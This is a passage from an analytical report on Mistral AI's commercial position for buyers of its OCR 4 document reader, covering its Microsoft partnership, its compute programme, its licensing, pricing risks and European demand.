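In 2024, Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership that gave Mistral access to its computing infrastructure. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*, Microsoft invested $16 million, which was to convert into shares, and the European Commission decided to examine the agreement.

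The direction of the payments changed in July 2026, when Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement for Microsoft to use part of Mistral's new computing capacity in Europe. The two companies will also look for enterprise customers together, pay for trial projects, hand out credits for Microsoft's cloud and run workshops. Mistral had 1,000 employees in May, according to VentureBeat. They could not visit all of Microsoft's customers themselves, so the gain in reach is large. A company that already buys from Microsoft can also try OCR 4 without approving a new supplier.

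Microsoft gives up little by selling a rival's document reader, because it can earn money from the computing whichever model the customer picks. That also limits how much Mistral can expect from Microsoft. *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026) points out that Mistral is one of many suppliers in Microsoft's catalogue, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and not its default choice for sensitive work. A Microsoft salesperson can recommend Content Understanding instead of Mistral's model to a customer who wants to process invoices.

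The agreement could give organisations that need to work offline more choice. It covers Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs on the customer's premises and can work without an outside connection. Patience writes that this extends to OCR 4. Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, mentions only Mistral's "open" models, which would exclude OCR 4, and the companies' announcement mentions OCR 4 only for Foundry. A hospital that wants to run OCR 4 this way should ask Microsoft to demonstrate it working offline.

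The deal fits poorly with Mistral's claim to independence. In February Mensch said that the company offered models, software and computing "fully independent from U.S. players". That was already an exaggeration. Mistral's data centres run on chips from Nvidia, an American company and a Mistral shareholder, and Google supplied much of the computing power for Mistral's API. Five months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, more accurately described the partnership as a way to "combine American and European technology".

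Microsoft has influence over Mistral as a large customer, but it has not gained control of the company. It took no new stake in July and did not take part in the September funding round. Patience compares it to an anchor tenant, the big shop whose rent makes a shopping centre viable, and adds that the commitment follows the production schedule of a new generation of Nvidia chips instead of a fixed multi-year contract. If those chips arrive late, Mistral may have to wait for the money.

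Mistral's independence matters less to an OCR buyer than where the software is hosted. A town hall that runs the container on its own server can keep processing pages even if Mistral's relationship with Microsoft breaks down.

### The August 2026 programme

Mistral's own infrastructure is the alternative to such partners. On 11 August, Mistral announced the regional endpoints and a plan to build up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

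Mistral is asking large companies for multi-year commitments to finance capacity on this scale. In return, they receive European Compute Units, which they can spend on any service that runs on Mistral's infrastructure. Mistral hopes their combined demand will support data centres that no single company could justify. Executives of ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel-technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts endorsed the plan in the announcement, but Mistral did not state how much any of these organisations had committed.

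A back office does not need these units. In the earlier example, one rented server read a million pages in 139 hours, so an insurer that bought years of capacity for such work would pay for idle machines. The programme affects OCR customers indirectly, by reducing the share of their pages that Mistral has to process on Google's computers.

The most disputed part of the announcement was the decision to host open-weight models from other companies, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that this "raised eyebrows". Mensch answered that hosting these models gave customers a choice while Mistral's regional controls protected their data. His answer is reasonable on confidentiality but does less to support Mistral's standing as a developer, since a company with a competitive model of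 its own has less reason to sell someone else's.

In October, Mistral published a blind comparison of coding quality alongside its new model, Large 4. Professional annotators rated Large 4 at 3.74 out of 5, above GLM-5.2 at 3.40 but below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had the highest score at 4.22. Mistral commissioned this comparison itself, as it did the one for OCR 4.

### Open models and a closed document reader

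Patience classes OCR 4, a specialist model, as a proprietary release in Mistral's commercial "Premier" tier. Customers can't keep it, although Mistral's home page introduced its "frontier and specialist open-weight models" in October 2026 with the words "We make the models. You keep them." Medium 3.5, which reached Foundry at the same time as OCR 4, is open-weight.

The August announcement contains the same mismatch. Mistral lists OCR among its specialist models, then praises open weights because they let customers inspect a model, adapt it and keep what they have built. The licence for the OCR container prohibits such inspection. When the contract ends, the customer can keep using Search Toolkit and the open-weight Mistral Small 4, but not the OCR model.

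Mistral has not explained the difference, but the reason may be commercial. Large 4 needs expensive servers, so many companies will pay Mistral to run it even if the weights are free. OCR 4 is small enough to run in a single container. If Mistral published the weights under a permissive licence, Amazon or any hosting firm could sell the same model for less than $4 per 1,000 pages without paying Mistral. Baidu and LightOn accept this risk with their own document readers.

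Mistral writes in its funding announcement that its approach keeps customers from being "locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". But Mistral alone decides all three for OCR 4, so the customer's main protection is that OCR is easy to replace. Charging for the product is reasonable, and many buyers will never want access to the weights.

### Risks for the buyer

Mistral has just raised €3 billion, so it is unlikely to run out of money soon, but its plans are expensive. It intends to spend $1.4 billion on data centres in Sweden, and CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* describes the financing of another near Paris. The revenue figures do not show whether the company makes a profit. Its competitors are also far richer. Anthropic is valued at $965 billion, about 40 times as much as Mistral, and The French Tech Journal reports that it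 has raised around $100 billion this year.

An accounts department is more likely to be hurt by a change in Mistral's priorities than by the company's bankruptcy. If Mistral needs its engineers for large models and data centres, it could stop improving its small document reader or withdraw it, which is another reason to negotiate a transition period.

Prices are another concern, having quadrupled in fifteen months. Mistral has a reason to raise them further because it needs to justify a high valuation. But another doubling would cost the insurer only $48,000 a year and add almost nothing to a billion dollars of revenue, so Mistral may care more about keeping such a customer than about charging it more. A large buyer can test this by asking for a price cap.

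Mistral discloses little about its training data. The OCR 4 launch post covers features, test scores and prices, but not the documents the model was trained on. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the training set included pages from the public benchmarks, or personal and copyrighted documents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a model that only reads documents may fall outside that category. Even for Large 4, Mistral disclosed mainly that the data spanned more than 160 languages, according to its launch post. A customer's legal department can at least ask Mistral for a written statement about the sources and a promise not to train on the customer's documents.

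Mistral faces several kinds of competition. FrenchWeb argues that progress by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers means open weights no longer set Mistral apart. American companies are putting their models into software that office workers already use. OpenAI, for example, extended its partnership with Atlassian, which makes project management software, on the day Mistral presented Large 4. The Canadian company Cohere competes for the same European contracts by installing its models on customers' existing infrastructure instead of building data centres. Sacra puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million, up 287% in a year. Most of this competition helps OCR buyers, who can use one supplier's offer to negotiate with another. It is a risk only for a company that has also tied its search system, language models and computing contract to Mistral.

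### Do European organisations pay more for a European supplier?

There is good evidence of demand. In February about 60% of Mistral's revenue came from Europe, and its partners included the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia. The Decoder attributed Mistral's growth mainly to fears that American foreign policy could cut Europe off from US technology. Four months later, the US order against Anthropic's models made those fears more concrete.

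Demand alone does not show that European organisations will pay Mistral more for being European, and no published figures show that they do. A public tender that a European supplier won despite charging more for an equivalent service would be direct evidence.

Mistral's price list is poor evidence of whether customers will pay more for a European supplier. Its EU endpoint costs 10% more than the global one, but customers pay a French company either way, so the surcharge measures at most what they will pay for the endpoint's location. Mistral hasn't published how many customers pay it. Comparisons with Google's prices don't settle the question either, because OCR 4.1 costs more for plain text but returns more, and Mistral is cheaper for custom fields.

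ASML and BNP Paribas, two of Mistral's best-known customers, also own shares in it. Another, Samsung, plans to use Mistral's models to improve chip production. A shareholder may accept a higher price or a weaker product because it gains when Mistral grows. These customers' contracts are a poor guide to what an ordinary hospital would pay.

Mistral's growth outside Europe suggests that customers are not paying a premium for its nationality. Bergqvist told Reuters that the customer base was growing particularly in Asia and North America, where buyers have no patriotic reason to choose a French company. They may value control over their data, or a second supplier in case the first fails, but a Canadian or Korean company could offer the same.

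European governments have backed Mistral as investors, with the Scaleup Europe Fund, the French public bank Bpifrance and the Luxembourg state all putting money into the September round. That money helps Mistral build data centres and train models, but it is not evidence that a town hall with a fixed budget would pay an extra dollar per 1,000 pages for a European supplier.
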